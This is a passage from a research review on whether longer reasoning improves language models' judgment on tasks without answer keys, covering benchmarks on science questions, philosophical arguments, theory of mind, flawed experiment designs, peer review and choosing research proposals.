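### What reasoning can do without a checker

A model can improve its judgment without any outside check by recalling a relevant fact that its first answer ignored, working through what would happen if an experiment succeeded or failed, comparing options against explicit criteria, or noticing its own mistakes. Early evidence about mistakes comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), which found that writing out the working helped models avoid the tempting wrong answers to trick questions, although ChatGPT models solved most of the questions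 even when the researchers forbade any working.

Liu and colleagues also found tasks on which deliberation hurts people but often helps models, such as choosing the best of four apartments, each with 80 features. People struggle because they can't hold so much information in mind, but a model can reread the list. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was clearly ahead, and from 50% to 62% when the options were closest. GPT-4o improved only when the best apartment was clearly ahead.

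The apartment task resembles choosing between research proposals by a list of criteria. Liu and colleagues defined the best apartment as the one with the highest average rating across its features, so a model could find it by adding up the ratings carefully. But research proposals have no agreed ratings. Longer reasoning may help a model apply criteria consistently without helping it decide which criteria matter.

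Another task was to say whether two statements contradicted each other, which is closer to finding a flaw in an argument. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, but the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.

Many research judgments also contain parts that a model can check for itself. The essay *rethinking verifiability* argues that an agent can verify subproblems and create its own checks as it works. For example, whether to spend a month testing if cleaner data improves a model is a matter of judgment, but whether the planned experiment is large enough is mostly arithmetic. If scores vary by about one point between runs and the expected improvement is half a point, the experiment needs about 64 runs with each kind of data, by a standard rule of thumb. A model can work out by thinking that three runs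 of each would probably miss the effect.

When a model checks its own research plan, a researcher can usually confirm a flaw it finds but has no comparable way to confirm that nothing is missing. Longer reasoning may therefore do more to eliminate bad plans than to identify excellent ones.

### What an effort sweep should find

These arguments make different predictions about what happens when the same model reasons for longer.

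| Argument | Expected result of more effort | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Large gains on tasks that resemble mathematics or code, shrinking as tasks become less similar | Equal gains on unfamiliar judgments, in a model trained mainly on checkable tasks |
| Selection | The best idea the model considers improves, but the idea it chooses doesn't | The chosen idea improves just as much |
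| Information | Scores rise and then level off below 100%, until the model gets new data | Scores keep rising on questions that the available facts can't settle |
| Common error | Repeated answers agree more closely but are hardly more accurate | Accuracy keeps rising well beyond what averaging short answers achieves |
| Patterns that are hard to put into words | Scores fall where quick impressions were good | Scores rise even on those tasks |
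| Reasoning helps without a checker | Scores rise where recall, calculation or explicit criteria matter | Scores stay flat on those tasks, although the model reasons for longer |

A flat curve would fit several of these arguments, so a good sweep needs more than one score per effort level. Researchers can save every idea the model considered and have experts grade them all, which would show whether the model fails to generate good ideas or fails to choose them. They can also compare one high-effort answer with the average of many low-effort answers, using the same total number of tokens. If the single long answer is more accurate, longer reasoning does something averaging can't. To test the information argument, they can give the model the result of a small pilot experiment once extra tokens have stopped helping. If accuracy then jumps, the model lacked facts.

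## Does longer reasoning raise scores on questions without a short answer?

In September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, Sprague and colleagues (2024) published *To CoT or not to CoT?*, an early study of where reasoning helps. CoT stands for chain of thought, which then usually meant prompting an ordinary model to write out its working. The team reviewed more than 100 papers, ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions, and found that chain of thought helped mainly in mathematics and other symbolic tasks, such as formal logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

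The results fit the simpler idea that writing out steps helps when the steps are calculations. They don't quite show a divide between checkable and uncheckable questions, because most of those tests had an answer key.

The finding may not carry over to trained reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on the GPQA science questions in 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. But those are different models, and some GPQA questions need calculation. Testing the same model at several reasoning-effort settings on both kinds of question gives better evidence, and *FrontierScience* includes such a test.

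### Short answers and research tasks side by side

OpenAI introduced the FrontierScience test in December 2025. Its Olympiad set has 100 questions written by former medallists and coaches of international science olympiads. The answer to each is a number, a formula or a short phrase. Its Research set has 60 tasks written by scientists, each of which should take a researcher at least three to five hours. A Research answer can earn up to 10 points on a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, and Wang and colleagues count 7 or more as correct. GPT-5 at high effort grades both sets. The models being tested couldn't browse the web.

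As GPT-5.2 used more reasoning tokens, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set. The table compares the two gains using several measures calculated from these scores.

| Measure of the gain | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9.6 | 7 |
| Growth relative to the starting score | 14% | 39% |
| Share of failures eliminated | 30% | 9% |
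| Increase in log-odds | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The Research gain is somewhat smaller in points, nearly three times as large relative to where it started, and less than a third as large as a share of failures. Log-odds are the usual compromise when two tests start from very different scores. If p is the success rate, the log-odds are

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 1% to 2% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. The two gains are close on this scale, and they may be even closer because Wang and colleagues round the Research scores to the nearest percent. With that rounding, the Research gain could be anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.48.

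GPT-5.2's gain from longer reasoning on the Research set is evidence against the strong claim that longer reasoning helps only with short, checkable answers. Whether it helps less on the Research set depends on the scale used to compare gains, and no scale is obviously correct.

However, o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, scored marginally lower on the Research set at high effort than at medium, which surprised Wang and colleagues. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which announced the test, doesn't mention this exception and describes longer thinking as improving accuracy for both models. The drop may well be chance, since each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 points, or it could be the kind of plateau that appears in mathematics. GPT-5 at high effort also tied with GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort on the Research set, at 25%, so a newer model and a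 higher setting together produced no improvement.

The starting scores depend partly on how the test was built. The question writers discarded or reworked questions that OpenAI's internal models already handled well. If they filtered one set more strictly than the other, that set's starting score would be lower for that reason alone, and every comparison in the table would change.

### A rubric is still an answer key

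One chemistry task in the Research set is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a family of dyes affects their properties. An answer earns a point for explaining how the size of a positive ion influences the reaction. A physics task about waves in a plasma awards points for deriving particular equations, so it is a mathematics problem with a longer answer. In both cases, an expert already knew what a good answer contained, and the grader only had to look for it. The Research set therefore tests open-ended writing about settled questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it largely leaves out proposing new hypotheses and directions.

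Rubrics may also reward longer reasoning more than research does. Each rubric item earns points separately, so a model that rereads its draft and adds two forgotten considerations will score higher. Completeness is more useful for explaining a reaction than for deciding which of two projects to fund, where one consideration may outweigh all the others.

The pass mark makes the size of the gain harder to interpret. An answer that improves from 4 points to 6 still fails, while one that improves from 6.5 to 7 now passes. If rubric scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the pass rate would rise from 18% to 25% if the average answer improved from about 5.2 points to 5.7. A 39% increase in successes could therefore come from a typical improvement of half a point out of ten. Average rubric points at each level of effort would be more informative than the pass rate.

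### Judging arguments that nobody can settle

Philosophy is a better source of questions without an answer key. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, but people who disagree about it can often agree that a particular objection is weak. This is the idea behind LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It contains 560 short texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects including decision theory, ethics and the risks of AI. Experts rated each argument, producing 2,140 ratings in all.

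*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier, smaller version with 951 rated arguments. The raters scored each argument from 0 to 1 on several questions, such as how central the disputed point is to the position and how successfully the argument attacks it. They then gave an overall rating.

One of their examples concerns the old problem of whether a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The text argues that it can:

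- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The stronger of two objections to the argument is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Three experts rated this objection between 0.95 and 1. They gave 0, 0 and 0.05 to the objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". That objection sounds plausible, but the premise only describes what someone believes.

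Claude Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs of analysis, in which it noted that the premise was grammatically a description, but it still accepted the bad objection and rated it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a conclusion without much real thought. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

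#### Thinking on and thinking off

Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without a trained thinking mode. They scored the models on pairs of arguments against the same text. If the model ranks the two arguments in the same order as the expert, the penalty is zero. Otherwise the penalty is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so a model that preferred the bad objection to the good one in the Aunt Dahlia example would get a penalty of about one point. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Random ratings scored 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080.

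Thinking improved the score in six pairs, worsened it in three and made no difference in one. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The average improvement across the ten pairs was about 0.001, which is tiny compared with the 0.093 gap between random ratings and GPT-5. Each score has a margin of error of around 0.02, which probably overstates the uncertainty when comparing two versions of a model on the same arguments. But the changes go in both directions, so it's hard to see a consistent benefit.

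This somewhat surprised Cooper and colleagues, because they believe longer reasoning can raise scores on the dataset. Their best guess is that models learn to think mainly on mathematics and code, and that what they learn doesn't carry over to philosophy. This is the training argument again, and the results fit it but don't rule out other explanations.

Even with thinking turned off, the models still reasoned in their visible answers, because the prompt led them to work through the argument, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia. The experiment therefore measures what a thinking mode adds to a written analysis, and an instant answer might have done much worse. The Mistral comparisons also don't isolate the effect of thinking, because the thinking model in each pair was trained separately.

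A judge could also do fairly well on this dataset by recognising the writing style, because most of the arguments that models wrote are weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Longer reasoning would add little to a rating based on style. If judges often rate this way, results on the dataset understate how much reasoning can help someone who has to assess the argument itself.

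#### Current models

LMCA now makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which launched in August 2026 (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The other two parts, worth 20% each, are easier to mark. ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model that assigns a 30% probability to A shouldn't assign 40% to both A and B being true. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about agents that interact with near-copies of themselves, and the best models already get nearly all of them right.

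The LMCA score in the index is

100 × correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings

as the research group Epoch AI explains. A model that rates everything slightly too harshly loses nothing, as long as its ratings rise and fall with the experts'. Because the experts don't fully agree with one another, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

The index doesn't report scores by reasoning effort, because its developers run every model at maximum effort with the largest token limit available. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, but that trend compares different models rather than the same model at different effort levels. Even at maximum effort, the models don't match the experts. Claude Opus 5, the top model at the launch, scored 73.6 on the whole index against an estimated ceiling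 of about 91, and the best LMCA scores were also well below their ceiling.

The evaluation group METR (2026) used LMCA when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, to help judge how much the model could speed up AI research. A few weeks later, METR made LMCA one of five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR published a broader assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In that assessment, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running LMCA at several levels of reasoning effort would show whether more reasoning could close such a gap, and it should take little work because the ratings already exist.

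Judging an objection in philosophy also differs from judging an experiment, which a separate test, Tampered ML, measures. Both tasks require a model to notice that a plausible claim doesn't follow, but a reviewer of an experiment can often point to a number or a line of code, while LMCA's raters have only the argument.

### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Some of the most striking evidence that longer reasoning can lower scores comes from tests of social reasoning. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. HiToM uses stories in which characters move objects and leave the room. If Sophia puts a pepper in a blue bottle and leaves, and Lily then moves it to a green pantry, Sophia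 should still think it is in the bottle. The hardest questions involve four such beliefs, asking where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the pepper is. ToMATO asks about the thoughts and feelings of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of everyday situations.

Gong and colleagues varied o3's reasoning effort on the ToMATO, ToMBench and HiToM benchmarks. It made no significant difference on the first two, but accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest.

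They also tested two Qwen3 models that can reason or answer directly with the same weights. The results are less one-sided.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Reasoning raised both models' scores on ToMBench and lowered both on ToMATO. On HiToM, it lowered the small model's score but raised the large model's by more than nine points, so reasoning doesn't always lower scores on complex questions about beliefs.

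Gong and colleagues attribute the harm to theory of mind being only weakly verifiable. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, whereas in social reasoning small errors build up and eventually overturn a correct first impression. This explanation would matter a good deal for research judgment, but their results don't fit it very well. HiToM is the most rule-bound of the three tests. A short program that tracked who was in the room could answer its questions, and a model can check each step against the story. ToMBench asks questions such as why one child smiles at another, and those answers are much harder to verify. If poor verifiability were the cause, extra effort should have done the most harm on ToMBench, but it did no harm on that test.

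A more mundane explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. That is about 8,000 characters at the usual rough rate of four per token, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. The limit may have cut off some of these answers before the model finished. If the limit also applied to o3, higher effort could have lowered its score by making it hit the limit more often.

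Running out of space would also explain one of the paper's more surprising results. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They take this as a sign that the later thinking was harmful, but stopping at 1,500 tokens also keeps the model from being cut off at 2,048 before it answers.

The limit can't explain every mistake. Gong and colleagues found real reasoning errors in wrong answers, such as updating a character's belief because of something that happened after the character had left the room. They also found that models tended to work backwards from the list of options to justify one of them. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Shorter reasoning could explain part of DeepSeek-R1's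 improvement. Still, a model that has to pick from a shortlist of research ideas could easily do the same, and it might do better if it first described what a good idea would look like.

Qwen3-32B would score higher on the hardest HiToM questions if there were a reliable way to choose between its quick and slow answers. Of 240 questions with four stacked beliefs, the model got 107 right with reasoning and 97 without, but only 58 right both ways. Choosing the correct answer whenever either was correct would have given 146 right, or 61%, compared with 45% for reasoning alone. Part of that increase comes from having two attempts, and achieving it would again require a verifier, which could be a program in HiToM's case.

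## Does longer reasoning help a model spot a flawed experiment?

Experimental plans are harder to check than mathematics but easier than philosophy. Spotting a flaw before an experiment runs saves money, because a flawed experiment uses as much computing time as a sound one. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a sound plan from a subtly damaged copy, and varied how much the models reasoned.

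### How the test plants a flaw

The plans come from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. A language model listed the set-up, data, controls and measurements of one experiment from each paper, marked missing details as unspecified, and turned the list into a plan. It then devised a single methodological flaw and edited a copy of the plan to include it. The median plan has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text.

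Further model checks removed pairs if the edit didn't change the experiment, if a reader would need the original paper to see the flaw, or if the wording revealed the edit. Ebadian and colleagues also dropped pairs that were easy for a panel of models, which left 1,858 pairs.

About a fifth of the flaws are confounded comparisons, in which a second factor changes along with the one under test. Suppose the original plan trains one model on raw text and another on cleaned text, for the same number of steps. A tampered copy might train the second model until its error stops falling. If that model performs better, the cause could be cleaner data or longer training, so the result no longer supports the claim that cleaning the text helps.

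Other flaws are harder to detect because they come with a justification. For example, a study might compare a classifier that goes straight from an image to a yes-or-no label with a system that first detects ten concepts, such as "has wings", and predicts the label from those. The tampered plan limits the direct classifier to as many parameters as the other system's last step, on the grounds that this keeps the comparison fair. But the last step has ten inputs and needs only 11 parameters, while the direct classifier might have 512 inputs and need at least 513. The limit severely handicaps the direct classifier, and a model will detect the flaw only if it works out what the limit would do.

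Each model judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing scores 25%, and always picking the first design scores zero. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer nearly 8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

The answer key has errors. Ninety-two people with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, one person per pair. They chose a design without knowing which was the original, then saw the planted flaw and decided whether it was real and serious. They accepted 79% of the pairs. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had missed, and correcting for this gives an estimate of 86% for the whole test. Reviewers accepted only 66% of the pairs that three strong models all missed, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are reasonable disagreements. A perfect judge that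 guessed on the invalid pairs would score about 90%, about 12 points higher than Opus 5.

### What more reasoning added

Ebadian and colleagues tested models with adjustable reasoning on 1,000 of the pairs, at each effort level the models support. Every model's accuracy rose with the number of tokens, though the gains were smaller at higher effort levels. The models only had to read two designs and choose one, so they used the extra tokens for reasoning, not for looking things up. The prompt asked for a written analysis before the choice, even at low effort. More reasoning still improved accuracy, whereas Cooper and colleagues had found that a thinking mode added almost nothing to a written analysis of philosophical arguments.

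The size of the gain is harder to determine, because the paper plots the results without listing the values and includes no mathematics test of the same models for comparison. The flattening at the top may also come partly from the invalid pairs, since models can't reliably give the "right" answer to those however long they reason.

The scoring rule mixes two kinds of improvement. If B is the share of pairs a model gets right in both orders and S is the share it gets right in only one, then

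accuracy over single presentations = B + S/2

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.6 got 43% of pairs right in both presentations and about 47% right in only one, so its accuracy over single presentations was roughly 66%. Suppose a model like this became consistent without getting better at noticing flaws, so that it always got half of those split pairs right and the other half wrong. Its score on the test would rise by more than 20 points, while its accuracy over single presentations stayed at 66%. Averaging several short answers can bring a similar gain. Reporting both measures at each effort level would show how much of the improvement came from noticing more flaws.

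More effort didn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because removing pairs that certain models found easy lowers those models' scores more than other models' scores.

### Effort and errors in finished papers

Results are more mixed when models have to find errors in whole papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 errors that authors had acknowledged in 83 of their own papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 6.0% of the errors with thinking turned on and 5.8% with it off. With four attempts, it found 18.6% and 14.1%, respectively. Because the model found so few errors in either mode, these results are weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help. On errors that could be found without looking at figures, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1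 found 14.8% and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, found 1.9%, but the two models were also trained differently.

A later system used far more compute on the same kind of problem. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on 29 errors in proofs and equations from SPOT. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them, and the tool, which uses the same model, found 26. The tool divides a paper into parts, gives the difficult parts more compute, has a separate agent review each part and merges the reports. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

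The tool's gain comes from organisation as well as extra reasoning, and checking proofs for errors is about the closest reviewing gets to mathematics. The comparison also counts only the known errors each method found, not the false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues explain that if a model raises ten issues each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance of including the critical one, ten readings leave someone with about 100 issues to check for one real error. OpenAI's o3 had this problem on SPOT, where going from one attempt to four doubled the share of errors it found, from 18.4% to 37.8%, but only about 6% of the issues it raised matched an acknowledged error.

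Even for proofs, extra effort doesn't help every model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared two settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 gradings. Reasoning rose from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400 and the cost quadrupled, but agreement on which proofs should pass stayed at 84%. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. On a different sample, agreement for the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at extra-high. Longer reasoning may help most when a model starts out as a poor judge, whether or not the subject has checkable answers.

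### Noticing a flaw and choosing it anyway

Even at maximum effort, Opus 4.6 changed its answer on nearly half the pairs in the main *Tampered ML* test when the order within each pair changed. When models got only one order right, it was usually the one with the original first.

These half-successes could have been luck. To check, Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare the reasoning behind each correct answer with the planted flaw. Across 8,781 cases, the 19 tested models identified the flaw and why it mattered 85.5% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the figure was 92%. In most of these cases, then, the model could find the flaw but chose the flawed design when the two designs swapped places.

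The reasoning behind wrong choices shows some of the ways this happens. One model identified that a design leaked information to the method under test, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Another called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag when the designs appeared in one order and a perfect solution when they appeared in the other. Models also treated common practice as evidence that a design was sound, relied on a false recollection of the original paper, or repeated the justification given in the tampered plan. Sometimes they criticised both designs and treated a fatal problem as equal to a minor one. Ebadian and colleagues don't count how often each mistake occurs, so it isn't clear which would be most worth fixing.

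*ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI peer-review system that found 27% of the errors inserted into 115 papers. Some of the errors it missed were recorded in its working notes but left out of the final review.

A longer chain of thought could help or hurt with mistakes like these. It gives a model more chances to see that one flaw is decisive, but also more chances to collect minor complaints about the sound design. The length of individual answers won't show whether longer reasoning helps, because models reason for longer when they find a case hard. Even on pairs they got right both times, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second.

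### Direction or length?

If models often find a flaw and then underrate it, telling them what to look for might help more than giving them extra time. Ebadian and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 pairs of experimental designs that at least one of three strong models had missed. Both models did better when the prompt said that one design contained a deliberate flaw. Naming the category of flaw, such as data leakage, produced the largest further gain. Opus 4.7 also did better after reading separate critiques of the two designs, without any hint that either had been altered.

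Part of the first gain may be an artefact of how the researchers chose the pairs. Both models' failures helped to define the difficult set, and a model that failed through bad luck would tend to do better on a second try, even with the same prompt. This effect can't explain the further gain from naming the category, because the researchers tested both hints on the same pairs.

A short hint about the category of flaw therefore helped on pairs that strong models had missed with plenty of reasoning. This is suggestive, but it isn't a fair comparison between guiding a model's reasoning and lengthening it, because the hints came from someone who knew the answer. A researcher with a new proposal doesn't know which kind of flaw it has, or whether it has one, so they would have to check for every category in turn. Nobody has yet compared such a checklist with undirected reasoning at the same number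 of tokens.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested instructions that anyone could write in advance. They inserted 177 errors into 15 astrophysics papers. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems such as a method that doesn't match the results. Each model reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of detailed instructions.

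| Model | Errors found, one sentence | Errors found, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The instructions helped two models a lot but barely helped GPT-5.5, perhaps because it already checked for these things. Detailed instructions probably also make a model write more, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of direction and length either. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt, since GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt beat both other models with 978 lines of instructions.

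Finding some errors also requires facts that neither instructions nor reasoning can supply. Zubeldia and colleagues' system always retrieves the cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, where the models' training already seemed to cover the literature.

### One proposal at a time

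Showing a model two nearly identical designs gives it a strong hint, because it can compare the texts and concentrate on the 21 or so words that differ. A researcher deciding whether to run an experiment usually has only one version.

When models scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, they all became less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the most accurate. It gave the original a higher average score than the tampered copy 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Writing a separate marking guide for each item didn't recover the lost accuracy. The effort sweep used only pairs, so it is still unknown whether longer reasoning helps in this more realistic setting.

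Searching a whole paper is harder still. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 test cases, each a machine-learning paper with an inserted error that undermines a central claim. GPT-5, the best of five models, located the error within three guesses 19.2% of the time and within ten guesses 39.1%. The scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the model that inserted them could find again.

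A model judging a single proposal also has to decide how much imperfection to accept. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from conference submissions, left out the results and labelled each proposal strong or weak using the original reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. A stricter prompt to reject anything not clearly sound cut this to 19.9%, but the share of strong proposals they approved also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%.

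The success rates on weak and strong proposals averaged about 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models reject more proposals, but it did not make them better at telling weak ones from strong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, rising from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Telling a model to look for a particular kind of flaw seems much more useful than telling it to be critical.

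The labels in *SoundnessBench* are imperfect, because the reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't. When experts relabelled 327 of the proposals after reading only the proposals themselves, the models still approved 64.8% of the ones these experts judged weak. But GPT-5.4 did catch gross mistakes. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 strong proposals with experiments that didn't fit the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

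### From recognising flaws to avoiding them

Recognising a planted flaw is close to a checkable task. Each pair in *Tampered ML* has one deliberate flaw and an answer fixed in advance, and the two designs differ so little that the difference can be examined word by word. Real proposals have several weaknesses, and sometimes nobody can tell which of two designs is better without running both. The gain from longer reasoning on the *Tampered ML* pairs may not carry over to more open choices, such as picking the safety proposals that experienced researchers would prefer, which Baig, Joren and Benton study in *TASTE*.

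The study also doesn't test whether models avoid such flaws when they design experiments themselves. Ebadian and colleagues note that the ability to produce good work can exist without the ability to recognise it, and vice versa. A model might write sound plans out of habit and still fall for a plausible excuse in someone else's, or it might criticise a leak in another plan and then build one into its own. A direct test would have a model design experiments at several effort levels and ask experts, who didn't know the level, to count the serious flaws.

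Getting better at recognizing flaws could still improve an agent's experiments if the agent drafted many plans and discarded the bad ones. But its drafts would differ in dozens of ways instead of one, so it would have to find flaws without the close comparison that made the planted ones easier to spot.

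## Does longer reasoning help a model find and recognise promising ideas?

A well-designed experiment can still waste a month if its question doesn't matter or its method never had much chance of working. Choosing what to work on requires both coming up with good ideas and recognising them, and longer reasoning could help with one but not the other. Neither ability can be scored against known correct answers, so researchers who test models on them use substitutes, such as the preferences of experienced scientists, the citations a paper later received, or the ideas that a field went on to publish.

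### Choosing between safety proposals

For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety projects in response to 45 prompts. In one prompt, a company whose defences against malicious instructions score well on tests but keep failing against new attacks wants to know what research would help. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

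A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues compared these researchers' preferences with the scores of others who hadn't taken part in the same discussions, and found that they agreed 77% of the time. They put agreement at 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

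Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are far ahead of most models at agentic work, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The scores may be low partly because Opus 4.6 graded and filtered the proposals before any person saw them, which probably removed the ones that a model could easily tell were weak. The remaining pairs may differ mainly in ways that models tend to miss.

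Baig and colleagues also tested five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at max when comparing two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when scoring each proposal separately. None of the other four models (Opus 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) improved in both formats.

This is the most direct evidence that longer reasoning can improve a model's choice between research ideas, but it isn't strong. A gain of 12 percentage points on 92 pairs is about 11 pairs, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Many pairs share a proposal, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get several pairs wrong. The best of five models will also tend to look better than it is. The second format is weaker confirmation than it seems because it uses the same proposals and human preferences.

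Fable 5 also did better when told what the researchers were looking for. It scored 60% with the scoring guide that the human raters used and 46% without it, a difference about as large as the gain from raising effort from low to max. Max effort was the standard setting for the test, so without the guide the model apparently reasoned at length and still did no better than guessing.

One of Fable 5's mistakes seems to recur in every train of thought. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, the model was right 69% of the time. Its overall score was 60%, so it can have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same prompt, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, against the guide's instructions. Fable 5 still did this at max effort. When Baig and colleagues hid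 the prompt, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. That is only about three pairs, but it fits Kraishan's test of anchoring, in which a specific instruction seemed to reduce a bias that longer reasoning had not reduced.

### Judging ideas by what happened later

Later events can serve as a standard in place of expert opinion. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models information from before a cutoff date and asked them to forecast what happened afterwards. The models had to predict which of four new papers would collect the most citations, which tier of conference award a paper would receive, what a professor would work on next, and how well AI models would score on various benchmarks. They worked offline and could use code to search and analyse files of earlier papers, citation counts and awards.

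Ye and colleagues varied how many messages an agent could exchange with its tools before it had to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 11 models.

| Model | 15 messages | 30 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7 | 28.2 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.9 | 25.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.2 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7 | 55.6 | 53.6 |
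| GPT-5.2 | 17.9 | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.3 | 38.7 | 37.7 |

All 11 models scored 12 to 29 points higher with 50 messages than with 15. All except Claude Opus 4.5 made most of that gain by 30 messages. Between 30 and 50 messages, three models lost a point or two, three gained less than one point, and five gained 5 to 13. The extra messages also used many more tokens. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly six times as many with 50 messages as with 15.

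These gains can't all come from better judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.9% with 15 messages, far below what guessing would have scored, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Ye and colleagues had another model examine 1,759 runs. About 36% ended in a right answer, 36% ended in a wrong one, and 29% ran out of messages first. A higher message limit raises the score simply by letting more runs finish. Accuracy among the finished runs at each limit would show whether the forecasts themselves improved.

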